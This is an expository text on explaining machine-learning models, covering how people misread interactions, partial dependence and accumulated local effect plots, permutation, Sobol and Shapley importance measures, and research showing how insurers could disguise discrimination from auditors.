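The habit of adding also depends on how the information is presented. *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks* reports two experiments by Collsiöö, Juslin and colleagues in which some people learned from numbers and others from verbal descriptions. Consistent with the division-of-labor hypothesis, those who saw numbers added in additive tasks and relied on remembered cases in non-additive ones. Those who saw words mostly relied on remembered cases in both kinds of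 task. Numbers helped people learn additive tasks but sometimes hindered them in non-additive ones.

The people who saw words did not generally add, even when adding would have worked, which does not fit well with the view that deliberate thought is additive by nature. Perhaps seeing a row of numbers prompts people to add them. If so, an explanation that lists a number for each variable in a model may encourage people to assume that the effects add.

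### What novices miss in a two-by-two graph

Adding does not explain why people overlook a variable that is in front of them. In *The Effect of Gestalt Laws of Perceptual Organization*, Ali and Peebles (2013) asked 42 psychology undergraduates to think aloud while trying to explain how the variables in a graph were related. Each graph showed two variables with two values each. Half the students saw line graphs and half saw bar graphs of the same data. Of the students with line graphs, 62% misinterpreted at least half of their graphs or could make no sense of them, compared with 24% of those with bar graphs.

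In a line graph of this kind, one variable runs along the horizontal axis and a legend identifies the other by colour. The most common error was to ignore the variable on the axis, which happened in about 17% of the line-graph trials. If a graph of the two medicines has Y on the axis and a line for each value of X, a novice might say that the score rises for patients off X and falls for patients on it. This describes the slopes correctly but leaves out Y, the medicine that makes the score rise or fall.

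Ali and Peebles attribute the error to the way people group what they see. A line joins two data points into one object, and its colour leads the eye to the legend, but nothing draws attention to the labels on the axis. In a bar graph, each cluster of bars stands directly above its label, and colour also links the bars to the legend. Students who were given bar graphs ignored each variable in only about 7% of trials.

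The researchers then tried to improve the line graph. When they added dashed lines from the data points to the axis, 40% of students failed, compared with 60% without the lines. With 40 participants, this difference could have been chance, and some students found the extra lines confusing. In another experiment, the researchers gave the data points at each position on the axis their own colour and put a patch of the same colour above the axis label. This cut failures from 55% to 15%.

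Even with the better graphs, none of the students identified a main effect or an interaction. Those who succeeded related all three quantities correctly, for example by reading off which combination gave the highest score, but did not describe how one variable changed the effect of the other. The researchers had asked for as many relationships as possible without asking about interactions directly, so some students may have understood more than they said. Still, people who can read a graph accurately may not notice an interaction in it.

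Experts in one study showed no sign of the novices' trouble with line graphs. In *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, Peebles and Ali gave the same kind of task to 42 academics in cognitive psychology and cognitive science. The experts identified about as many effects with line graphs as with bar graphs and took about as long, at 71 and 85 seconds per graph. With 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

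Experts recognise crossed lines as one kind of interaction and parallel lines as the absence of one, and this knowledge lets them override the visual grouping that misleads novices. One participant with a line graph said, "Straight away I see an interaction". Among experts who both named an interaction and described it, 80% of those with line graphs named it first, compared with 54% of those with bar graphs. Those with bar graphs more often worked through the details before concluding that there was an interaction. Even so, the experts mentioned both a main effect and an interaction in only about a quarter of trials, although six of the eight graphs contained both.

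### Learning that causes do not add

People also tend to assume that causes add when they learn from events. Suppose a patient on Y scores 60 and a similar patient on both medicines also scores 60. Someone who assumes that the effects add will naturally conclude that X does nothing, but the scores show this only for patients who take Y. In the example, X raises the score by 20 points for patients who do not take Y.

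Psychologists call this kind of inference blocking, because what people know about one cause stops them from crediting another. In *Outcome Additivity and Outcome Maximality Influence Cue Competition in Human Causal Learning*, Beckers, De Houwer and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would stop making this inference if they learned that the effects of causes do not always add up. They asked 88 students to work out which foods gave a fictitious patient an allergic reaction. One group first saw that two foods each caused a moderate reaction and together caused a strong one. The other group saw that the same two foods together still caused only a moderate reaction.

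All the students then learned that a different food, say cheese, caused a moderate reaction, and that cheese with nuts caused the same moderate reaction. Students who had seen effects add largely dismissed nuts as a cause. The others were much less inclined to do so, even though the 40 practice trials had involved neither food. In another experiment, the practice trials had a similar effect when they came after the cheese and nut trials. The students could therefore revise their assumption about how causes combine and reinterpret what they had already seen.

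People can also learn that an effect needs two causes together. In *Developmental differences in learning the forms of causal relationships*, Lucas, Gopnik and Griffiths (2010) showed four-year-olds and university students a machine that lit up and played music when certain objects were on it. Some participants saw three objects each fail to start the machine alone, and then saw one pair start it. They then saw three new objects in events that fitted more than one rule, and had to decide which ones helped to start it. One of these objects would seem a likely cause only to someone who expected causes to work in pairs.

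Both children and adults chose this object more often after seeing the successful pair than after seeing objects that worked on their own, and the children chose it more often than the adults did. Young children are unlikely to have greater mental capacity than university students, so capacity can't explain the adults' reluctance. Lucas and his co-authors suggest that adults have more experience of causes that work independently and need more evidence to stop expecting them to work this way. In an earlier experiment they describe, adults who had seen a successful pair rated the corresponding object at only 3.08 on a scale from 0 to 10, while adults who had seen single objects work rated it at 0.23.

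Adults do better when they can run their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a similar machine and four objects. Some chose which objects to test, while others watched a recording of someone else's tests. When the machine needed all of the right objects together, 69% of those who ran the tests identified exactly those objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. Planning tests evidently helped only when people saw the results of the tests they had planned.

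People misread interactions partly because the evidence for them is harder to interpret. Suppose people are testing which objects start a machine. If any one of the right objects is enough, an object that starts the machine alone must be one of them. If two objects start the machine together, people need more tests to find out whether either would have been enough alone. Among adults who ran their own tests, 34 of 51 worked out both the objects and the rule when the causes had to act together, compared with 48 of 51 when any one of them was enough.

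These results are evidence against the strongest form of the additive account, in which people can form explicit rules only when effects add. In this experiment, 82% of the adults who ran their own tests chose the correct rule, compared with 69% of those who watched. However, they only had to choose between two rules that the researchers described, which is easier than thinking of an interaction unprompted. Someone who reads a finished explanation of a model is like the people who watched, because somebody else has already chosen which cases to show.

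## How is one variable's average effect drawn?

The most widely used graph of a variable's effect in a trained model shows averages and leaves out the individual cases. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced it in *Greedy function approximation* (2001) as the partial dependence plot. Anyone who can run the model and has some data can draw one:

1. Choose a value for the variable, such as an age of 40.
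2. Give every case in the data that value, leaving all the other variables as they are.
3. Run the model on the altered cases and average its predictions.
4. Repeat with other values and join the averages into a curve.

As a formula, with n cases and cᵢ standing for the values of all the other variables in case i:

PD(x) = (1/n) · Σ f(x, cᵢ)

In the example of the two medicines, taking everyone off Y gives a score of 50 for the half of patients who don't take X and 70 for the half who do, an average of 60. Putting everyone on Y gives everyone a score of 60. The curve for Y is therefore flat at 60, although Y changes every patient's score by 10 points. The curve for X rises from 55 to 65. When the variables are independent, as they are here, partial dependence is the constant plus the variable's main effect from the functional ANOVA decomposition.

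Friedman recommended the average as a summary only if the variable's effect does not depend too strongly on the other variables. If the model adds the variable's contribution to everything else, the curve has the right shape. If the model multiplies the contribution by everything else, the curve is scaled by the average of that multiplier, so it keeps the right shape unless the average is zero, which makes it flat. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulate such a case in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, where a variable's slope is +5 in half of the cases and −5 in the other half, so its partial dependence curve is nearly flat.

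Partial dependence also works for two variables at once, which gives a surface instead of a curve. Friedman trained a model on 13,317 garnets to predict how much titanium dioxide each contained from its other chemicals and where it came from. The surface for gallium and zirconium showed that neither made much difference when the other was at its lowest, and that each mattered more as the other increased. The separate curves for the two elements could not have shown this. (The H-statistic, a measure of interaction, compares surfaces of this kind with the single curves.)

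### One line for each case

Friedman suggested checking the average curve against the curves for a few randomly chosen cases. Goldstein and his co-authors turned this idea into the individual conditional expectation plot, which has one line for every case. Each line shows how the model's prediction for that case changes as one variable changes and the others stay at their real values. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines.

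For medicine Y, the lines of patients off X rise from 50 to 60, and the lines of patients on X fall from 70 to 60. A reader can see that the flat average combines two opposite effects. Parallel lines mean that a variable does not interact with any other in the model, and lines of different shapes mean that it does. Differences in slope are hard to see when the lines start at very different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw a centred version, which subtracts each line's starting value. The lines for Y then start at zero and end at +10 or −10.

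They applied the method to a clinical trial in which 156 people with depression received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. A model used the treatment and 37 other facts about each person to predict how severe their depression would be after 15 weeks. The partial dependence curve for treatment was flat, but the centred lines ranged from −3 to +3 points on the rating scale, almost 20% of the range of scores in the trial. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married people and from paroxetine for unmarried people.

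Each line includes a prediction for a treatment that the person never received, so the plot shows what the model learned and can't establish that the treatments work this way. To check whether such a pattern could be an accident of training, Goldstein and his co-authors hide the real plot among 19 decoys. They make the decoys by fitting an additive model, scrambling its errors to create new data without the interaction, and training the same kind of model as the original on that data. If there were no interaction, a viewer would pick out the real plot only one time in 20. The real plot for the depression trial was easy to spot. In a second test, on the acidity (pH) of white wines, viewers could easily have confused the real plot with a decoy.

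Individual lines become unreadable when there are too many. Goldstein and his co-authors had data on 5,000 wines and drew only a fraction of the lines. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of explanation methods for insurance, also warns that these plots soon become overloaded as the number of cases grows.

Drawing only a sample of the lines reduces the clutter, but it doesn't help much if the lines differ for many reasons. In a model with ten yes-or-no variables, the plot for one of them can have 512 different lines, one for each combination of the other nine. Colour can show the influence of one other variable, or perhaps two. If more are involved, a reader can see that the plotted variable interacts with others, but not which ones. A guide for clinical researchers, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), recommends adding individual lines to partial dependence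 plots or drawing a separate average for each value of a second variable. Other methods search for subgroups of cases whose lines have similar shapes.

### Cases that cannot exist

Both kinds of plot change one variable and leave the others alone, which can produce impossible cases when variables are correlated. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the month, the season and other variables. Changing the month but not the season can produce a July in winter.

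*Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that analyse the spectra of atmospheres. A very high reading at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres occurs only when an atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide, and the readings at 4.2 and 4.4 are then high as well. Raising only the 4.3 reading therefore creates a spectrum that no atmosphere could produce.

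The model still returns a prediction for an impossible case, but its training data provides no basis for that prediction. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), the statistician Daniel Apley shows how such predictions can distort partial dependence curves. He trained a decision tree on 200 generated cases in which two variables, x₁ and x₂, were almost equal and the output was x₁ + x₂². The partial dependence curve was much too high for small values of x₁ because the average included cases with a small x₁ and a large x₂. Such cases never occurred in the data, and the tree's predictions for them were far too high. He then trained neural networks on 50 new sets of similar data with some random error added, and many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

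*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) suggests that collections of trees distort the curves less than neural networks do, because a tree's predictions for impossible cases can't go beyond the values it learned from real ones. The paper did not test this explanation directly. The predictions of Apley's tree were limited in the same way, but its curve was still badly wrong.

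Individual lines can at least show where the problem occurs. Goldstein and his co-authors put a dot on each line at the case's real value, so any stretch of lines without dots is extrapolation. In the wine model, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then rose again. The rising stretch had no dots, so it was not evidence about real wines.

A simple way to avoid impossible cases is to average the model's predictions only over real cases that have a given value, or one close to it. Friedman considered this conditional average but preferred partial dependence, because the conditional average also includes the effects of correlated variables. Suppose an insurer's model uses years of driving experience but not age. Older drivers usually have more experience, so the average prediction would still change with age, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model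 uses age.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed accumulated local effects to avoid both problems. His method uses only small changes to real cases, and looks at how much the prediction changes instead of how high it is. The calculation has these steps:

1. **Local differences.** Divide the variable's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each. For every case, predict the output with the variable at the upper end of the case's own interval and again at the lower end, leaving the other variables alone. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
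2. **Conditional averaging.** Average these differences within each interval, so that each average comes only from cases whose real values lie there.
3. **Accumulation.** Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value of interest.
4. **Centring.** Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

In symbols, with interval k running from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and containing nₖ cases:

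ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

The first sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains x, and the second covers the cases in interval k.

The subtraction in the first step removes the influence of correlated variables. In Apley's example, the output is x₁ + x₂². Both predictions for a case contain the same x₂², so subtracting one from the other leaves only the width of the interval. Adding up the widths gives a straight line, the correct effect of x₁. Apley's curves for the tree and for all 50 sets of neural networks were close to the true effects.

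The method is also fast, because it needs only two predictions per case however many intervals there are. Partial dependence needs a prediction for every case at every point on the curve. Apley compared the two methods on US census data for 30,162 people, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each accumulated curve took about 9 seconds with 500 intervals, and each partial dependence curve took about 9 minutes with 100 points. They gave nearly identical results, so correlated variables do not always distort partial dependence.

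Accumulated local effects can require more data, because each average uses only the cases in one interval. In simulations for *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) found that these curves were particularly sensitive to the number of cases. They also compared curves drawn from the model's training data with curves drawn from separate data. Separate data are preferable in theory, but the bias from using training data was negligible, and the number of cases mattered more.

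Apley's method can also draw a surface for two variables, but the surface is easy to misread because it leaves out both main effects. In the census model, with the main effect of working hours added back, the log-odds of a high income rose by about 0.6 for 75-year-olds as their weekly hours went from 35 to 80. The surface for age and working hours fell by 0.5 over the same range, so someone looking only at the surface might conclude that longer hours reduced their chance of a high income.

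The single curves have the same weakness as partial dependence when effects cancel. Medicine Y has only one step, from not taking it to taking it, and the average change at that step is zero. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAILS* that the local differences still contain the missing information. If these differences vary among cases at the same value of a variable, that variable must interact with another in the model. Plotting the differences before averaging them would show the +10 and the −10.

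### Three curves for one function

A small example shows how much the three averages can differ. Suppose a model multiplies two variables, f = x₁ · x₂, and that in the data the two are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

To draw a partial dependence curve for x₁, we set x₁ to each value in turn and average the model's prediction over all the values of x₂. The average of x₂ is ½, so the curve is x₁/2.

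The accumulated local effects method starts with a small increase in x₁, which changes the output by x₂ times that increase. Cases near a given x₁ have an x₂ of the same size, so the curve's slope there is x₁. Accumulating the slope from zero gives x₁²/2, and centring the curve then subtracts ⅙.

For the conditional average, we use only cases that really have the given x₁. Their x₂ is the same, so the curve is x₁².

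| Value of x₁ | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effect, before centring | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three calculations are correct, but they suit different questions. The conditional average is the model's average prediction for cases with a certain value of a variable. An insurer could use it to forecast claims from its 70-year-old customers. The conditional average attributes the whole rise from 0 to 1 to x₁, although x₂ rises at the same time. Accumulated local effects divide that rise equally, with x₁²/2 for one variable and x₂²/2 for the other.

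Partial dependence shows what the average prediction would be if one variable had the same value in every case and nothing else changed. The health service needs to know this when it considers giving Y to everyone. In the multiplication example, though, the average includes predictions for cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 0.9 with x₂ = 0.1.

Accumulated local effects are suited to showing how the prediction responds to small changes in a variable, among cases already near each value. They are less suitable for large changes, because the curve adds up small changes measured on different cases. The curve rises by 0.5 between 0 and 1, but there may be no case whose output would change by that much. A case that starts at zero has x₂ = 0, so raising its x₁ to 1 would leave the output at zero.

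The choice also depends on whether someone wants to understand the model's formula or its predictions for real cases. A model that squared x₂ and ignored x₁ would make the same predictions on these data, and its conditional average would still be x₁². Its partial dependence and accumulated local effects for x₁ would both be flat, correctly showing that the formula does not use x₁. But data of this kind could never show which formula was right.

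Apley discusses a similar case where x₁ and x₂ follow a bell curve around zero with correlation ρ. Partial dependence is flat at zero, while his own definition gives an accumulated effect of ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (The paper omits the division by two.) He calls the debate about which is more revealing "largely academic", because people should not interpret main effects on their own when an interaction is strong. This is right for readers who can also see the interaction, but those who have only the single curve still need to know which of the two effects it shows.

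None of these curves necessarily shows what would happen if someone changed the variable in the real world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, which is used to estimate causal effects. Partial dependence can therefore estimate a causal effect if the model predicts well and the other variables account for every common cause of the variable and the outcome, but include none of the variable's own effects. If Y worked partly by lowering blood pressure, and blood pressure was also in the model, the curve for Y would leave out that part of its effect.

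Zhao and Hastie tried this with air pollution and house prices around Boston. They assumed that pollution did not affect the other variables, such as the crime rate and the size of the houses. The curves suggested that pollution made little difference to prices until it reached a fairly high level, where prices dropped. Even with their assumption, they left open whether the drop was due to pollution or to a cause missing from the model.

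### Hiding discrimination from the plot

A dishonest company can also use impossible cases to disguise its model. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), Xi Xin, Giles Hooker and Fei Huang altered models so that their partial dependence plots looked neutral while most predictions for real people stayed the same. This matters because US insurance regulators say in their guidance that they expect companies that set prices with tree-based models to provide plots of each variable's effect.

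The method requires a model that can tell real cases from artificial ones. Xin and his co-authors trained a classifier on a mix of real data and artificial cases, in which they had drawn each variable independently. For example, an 80-year-old who has only just learned to drive is probably an artificial case generated for a plot. The altered model gives the original prediction for any case that looks real. For a case that looks artificial, it returns a number that brings the average to whatever the company wants.

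Suppose the original model gives 80-year-olds an average risk score of 70 among the plausible cases, and the company wants the plot to show 50. If half of the cases used for that point on the curve look artificial, the altered model can score each of them 30, since half of 70 plus half of 30 is 50. In general, if a share λ of the cases look artificial and the rest average r, the score needed to reach a target t is

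g = (t − (1 − λ) · r) / λ

Repeating this for every age flattens the whole curve.

Xin and colleagues tested the method on a French car insurance dataset with about 100,000 policies, where they largely flattened the curves for the driver's age and the car's value at the same time. They did the same for age and race in a model that predicted reoffending, using records of about 5,800 people from Florida. When they kept more of the original predictions, the plots were generally further from the flat target.

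The method works even when correlations are weak. In a simulation with six variables, each pair had a correlation of only 0.3, which is hard to see on a scatter plot. The altered model made an influential variable look almost irrelevant and gave an irrelevant one a steep slope, while leaving 92% of the predictions unchanged. The method requires some dependence between the disguised variable and the others, because otherwise no combination of values would look artificial. It also assumes that the auditor can run the model and examine the data but can't inspect the code.

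A company can also mislead an auditor through the data it supplies. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) show in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* that altering the data used to draw the plot can bend the curve in a chosen direction, even when the model is unchanged.

Xin and his co-authors propose several checks. Drawing every individual line can reveal the strange predictions for artificial cases, as it did for age in the Florida data. Drawing only the average and the 10th and 90th percentiles, the usual way to reduce clutter, hid most of this evidence. They add that a company could probably refine the manipulation so the lines look less suspicious. An auditor can also fit a generalized additive model to the predictions and check whether its curves disagree with the partial dependence plots. Correlations between variables show where manipulation would be easiest, but given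 the simulation, weak correlations don't rule it out.

They advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model is fair, particularly when the company and the auditor have opposing interests. The conditional average is harder to disguise this way because it uses only predictions for real people, most of which stay the same. It will still show if older drivers pay more. It can't show whether the model uses age itself or something correlated with age, so an auditor who needs to know that would have to examine the model more directly.

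## How is a model's reliance on one variable measured?

An auditor who can run a model can check whether it relies on age by scrambling the ages in the data and measuring how much worse the predictions become, which gives an importance score for age. An effect has a direction and a size, but importance has no direction, so a medicine that adds 10 points to the score of every patient who takes it is as important as one that subtracts 10. Opposite effects also don't cancel out, so most measures give medicine Y a positive importance even though its average effect is zero.

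### Shuffling one column

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The method works with any model:

1. Measure the model's average error on cases with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle the values of one variable among the cases, leaving the other variables alone.
3. Measure the error again, without retraining the model. The increase is the variable's importance.

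Suppose the model of the two medicines predicts every score perfectly, so its error starts at zero. Shuffling X gives half of the patients the wrong value. A wrong value moves the prediction by 20 points for patients off Y, which is a squared error of 400, and makes no difference for patients on Y. A quarter of all patients therefore have a squared error of 400, and the average over all patients is 100. Shuffling Y also gives half of the patients the wrong value, which moves each of their predictions by 10 points. Their squared error is 100, and the average over all patients is 50.

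Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this quantity model reliance and usually express it as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. The ratio is undefined for a perfect model, because the original error is zero. If the patients' real scores varied around the predictions with a variance of 25, the ratio would be 125/25 = 5 for X and 75/25 = 3 for Y.

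They also show how the importance of a yes-or-no treatment depends on its effects. When the treatment is independent of the other variables and the model is correct on average for every type of patient, their result reduces to

increase in error = 2p(1 − p) · (average effect² + variance of the effect)

where p is the share of patients who receive the treatment. X has an average effect of 10, and its effects of 20 and 0 have a variance of 100, which gives ½ · (100 + 100) = 100. Y has an average effect of 0, and its effects of +10 and −10 also have a variance of 100, which gives 50. All of Y's importance therefore comes from its interaction with X. But a medicine that added 10 points for everyone would have an importance of 50 too, so the score alone can't show whether a variable interacts with anything.

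The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, recommends repeating the shuffle, while Fisher and his colleagues average the error over every possible pairing of cases. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found that the main random-forest programs calculate permutation importance in different ways and that their results approach different quantities as the data grow, so more data does not settle the disagreement.

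### Shares of the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', measure importance by how much of the variance of a model's output depends on a variable. The first-order index is the share of the variance that disappears, on average, when we learn the value of that variable. The total index is the share that remains when we know every other variable:

first-order index of xᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

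total index of xᵢ = E[Var(f | all variables except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

Here E means an average, and the bar means "given". In the example, the four scores have a variance of 50. Patients on X score 70 or 60, and patients off X score 50 or 60. The variance within each group is 25, half the total, so X has a first-order index of 0.5. Patients on Y all score 60, with no variance, while patients off Y score 50 or 70, with a variance of 100. The average of these two variances is 50, equal to the total variance, so Y has a first-order index of 0.

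The same figures give the total indices. Knowing only Y leaves a variance of 50, all of which depends on X, so X has a total index of 1.0. Knowing only X leaves 25, so Y has a total index of 0.5.

When the variables are independent, the first-order index measures only a variable's main effect, while the total index adds every interaction that involves it. The interaction between medicines X and Y makes up half of the variance and is counted in full for both, so their total indices sum to 1.5. A five-way interaction would be counted five times. For example, if five independent variables are each yes or no with equal probability, and a model's output depends only on whether the number of yeses is even, each variable has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

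Permutation importance counts interactions in the same way. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, with squared error, a perfect model and independent variables, a variable's permutation importance is twice its total index before the division by Var(f). X's score of 100 is twice the 50 points of variance that involve X, and Y's score of 50 is twice the 25 points that involve Y.

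Sobol indices and permutation importance can give opposite results for a bad model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that Sobol indices are calculated only from the model's predictions, without comparing them with the true outcomes. If a model predicted patients' health from their lottery numbers alone, those numbers would have a total Sobol index of 1 but a permutation importance of zero, because shuffling them would not make the predictions any less accurate.

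Shapley effects avoid the double counting by using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. We add the variables one at a time, record how much explained variance each one adds, and average over all possible orders. If we learn X first, it explains 25 and Y then adds 25. If we learn Y first, Y explains nothing and X then adds 50. X averages 37.5 and Y averages 12.5.

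| Measure | X | Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Total index | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) explains that, for independent variables, this average divides the variance of each interaction equally among the variables in it. A variable's Shapley effect therefore lies between its two Sobol indices. The shares are easy to read as percentages, but they leave out information that the indices contain. For example, Y would also have a share of 0.25 if it had a main effect of that size and no interactions. The gap between its first-order and total indices shows that it acts entirely through its interaction with X. Shapley effects also take more computation, since an exact calculation for ten variables needs the variance explained by each of 1,023 groups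 of variables.

### Variables that carry the same information

Shuffling can exaggerate the importance of correlated variables, because it creates the same impossible cases that distort partial dependence plots. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested this on 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 cases, each with an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. The first five variables each had a weight of 1. When all ten were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regression. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above the other three for forests and neural networks, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2. The ranking was still correct for linear regression, so the error required both correlated variables and a flexible model.

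Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives. In conditional permutation, each case receives a new value that is plausible given its other variables, so a patient recorded as male can't be relabeled as pregnant. Another method, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), trains a new model without the variable and compares its error with the original model's. For a linear model that fits well, simple formulas show how the methods differ. Let β be the variable's coefficient, v its variance, and r the part of that variance that the other variables can't predict.

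| Method | Importance in a linear model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2β²v |
| Conditional permutation | 2β²r |
| Removal and retraining | β²r |

The factor of two arises because a model given shuffled values of X still uses them as if they were correct, while a model retrained without X predicts an average. For the two medicines, the best prediction without X is 60 for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 50, compared with 100 when X is shuffled.

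With r in place of v, importance measures only what a variable contributes beyond the others. Suppose a model has the outdoor temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Either column can replace the other, so r is zero and both get an importance of zero, even if temperature matters more than any other variable. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest also removing correlated variables together. In hourly data on bicycle rentals, they found that temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low when they retrained the model on the shuffled data, probably because the season and other weather readings carry much of the same information.

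Researchers still disagree about whether this reduction is a flaw. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats it as a serious underestimate and proposes a measure based on small changes to real cases. Borgonovo and colleagues treat it as correct. Using Hooker and Mentch's formula, they calculated that the conditional importance of the first variable fell from 0.167 to 0.033 as its correlation with the second rose from 0 to 0.9. They also tried a measure based on accumulated local effects, which rated the two correlated variables as highly as the other three with the same weight. This result is correct for someone who wants to know the variables' weights, but wrong for someone deciding which measurements to stop collecting.

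The results of conditional permutation also depend on how well the correlations between variables are modeled. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions on the Boston house-price data. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, although predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of only about 84. One way of restricting the shuffle reduced the importance to 0.72, and another only to 54. The restrictions made much less difference for a random forest trained on the same data.

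Shuffling a variable can make it seem important even when it is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues generated data with two nearly identical variables that were independent of the outcome, and trained a linear model with interactions. The model included 0.36 times the first variable minus 0.36 times the second. These terms nearly cancelled in the original data, but shuffling either variable stopped them from cancelling and increased the error. Conditional permutation and retraining correctly showed that neither variable mattered.

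Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can show both whether a variable predicts the outcome alone and whether it adds anything to the other variables. For example, a model trained only on medicine Y does no better than guessing the average, but removing Y from the full model raises the error by 25. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) divides the increase in error from removing a variable into the variable's standalone contribution, a contribution from interactions and a part due to overlap with other variables. For Y, the whole 25 comes from the interaction. In real data on wine quality, citric acidity shared most of its contribution with volatile acidity.

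A related dispute is about SAGE, which uses Shapley's averaging to divide a model's accuracy among its variables. Ewald and colleagues link a variable's score under one version of SAGE, which ignores correlations, to whether the variable predicts the outcome by itself. They assume that the variables are independent and the model is optimal. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that this version always gives a score of zero to a variable the model doesn't use. The objection matters most when variables are correlated. For example, if a model uses only the temperature in Celsius, the temperature in Fahrenheit scores zero even though it predicts the outcome just as well. Ewald and colleagues' assumption of independence excludes this case.

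Shapley effects have the opposite problem, since they can give credit to a variable that the model ignores. Owen and Prieur consider a model that returns x₁, where x₁ and x₂ follow a bell curve with correlation ρ. The unused x₂ receives ρ²/2 of the credit, or 32% if the correlation is 0.8. They find this reasonable because x₂ helps to predict the output, but it would mislead an auditor asking whether an insurer's model uses age. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists among the method's limitations that it cannot separate interaction from dependence.

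Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude in *Feature Importance* (2023) that Shapley values are far more complicated than removal and retraining, take far more computation, and offer little more. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of removal scores across models with every possible selection of the other variables. This averaging does solve the problem of the two temperature columns, which would share the credit equally instead of both getting zero.

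### Equally accurate models that rely on different variables

Even a perfect measure of reliance applies to only one model. Suppose the hospital also records whether each patient takes exactly one medicine, and call this variable Z. One model might use X and Y, with the formula from the original example. Another might use X and Z:

score = 50 + 10·X + 10·Z

Both models always predict correctly. In the first, X has a permutation importance of 100 and Y of 50. In the second, X and Z each have 50 and Y has zero. Removing any one of the three variables and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because its value can always be worked out from the other two. This method would therefore give all three an importance of zero. Checking the correlation between each pair of variables would not detect this dependence, since all of those correlations are zero.

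Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. To account for it, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici measure model class reliance. They choose a class of models and a tolerance, then find the lowest and highest reliance on the variable among all models in the class whose error is within that tolerance of a reference model's. If the highest value is low, models in the class can omit the variable with little loss of accuracy. Every good model in the class relies heavily on the variable if the lowest value is high.

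They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using records of 3,373 people from Broward County, Florida. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they trained their own models to predict its scores for violent reoffending. Among models with an error at most about 10% above the reference model's, scrambling race and sex together multiplied the error by 1.00 to 1.56, while scrambling age, number of previous offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61.

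Fisher and his colleagues concluded that race and sex played at most a modest part in the scores. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of their good models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, directly or through related variables missing from the data. A low reliance on race also doesn't prove that a system is fair because, as they acknowledge, the number of previous offences can be a proxy for race when the police arrest some groups more often than others for the same behaviour.

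Rankings of variables based on the single best model can be very unstable. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked variables by how much removing each one worsened the best decision trees, and compared the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000. It used a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The coefficient was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on one called "anneal" and −0.22 on one called "bank". When the best 100 trees replaced the single best tree, it rose to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64, so a fairly small set of good models may be enough for a rough ranking.

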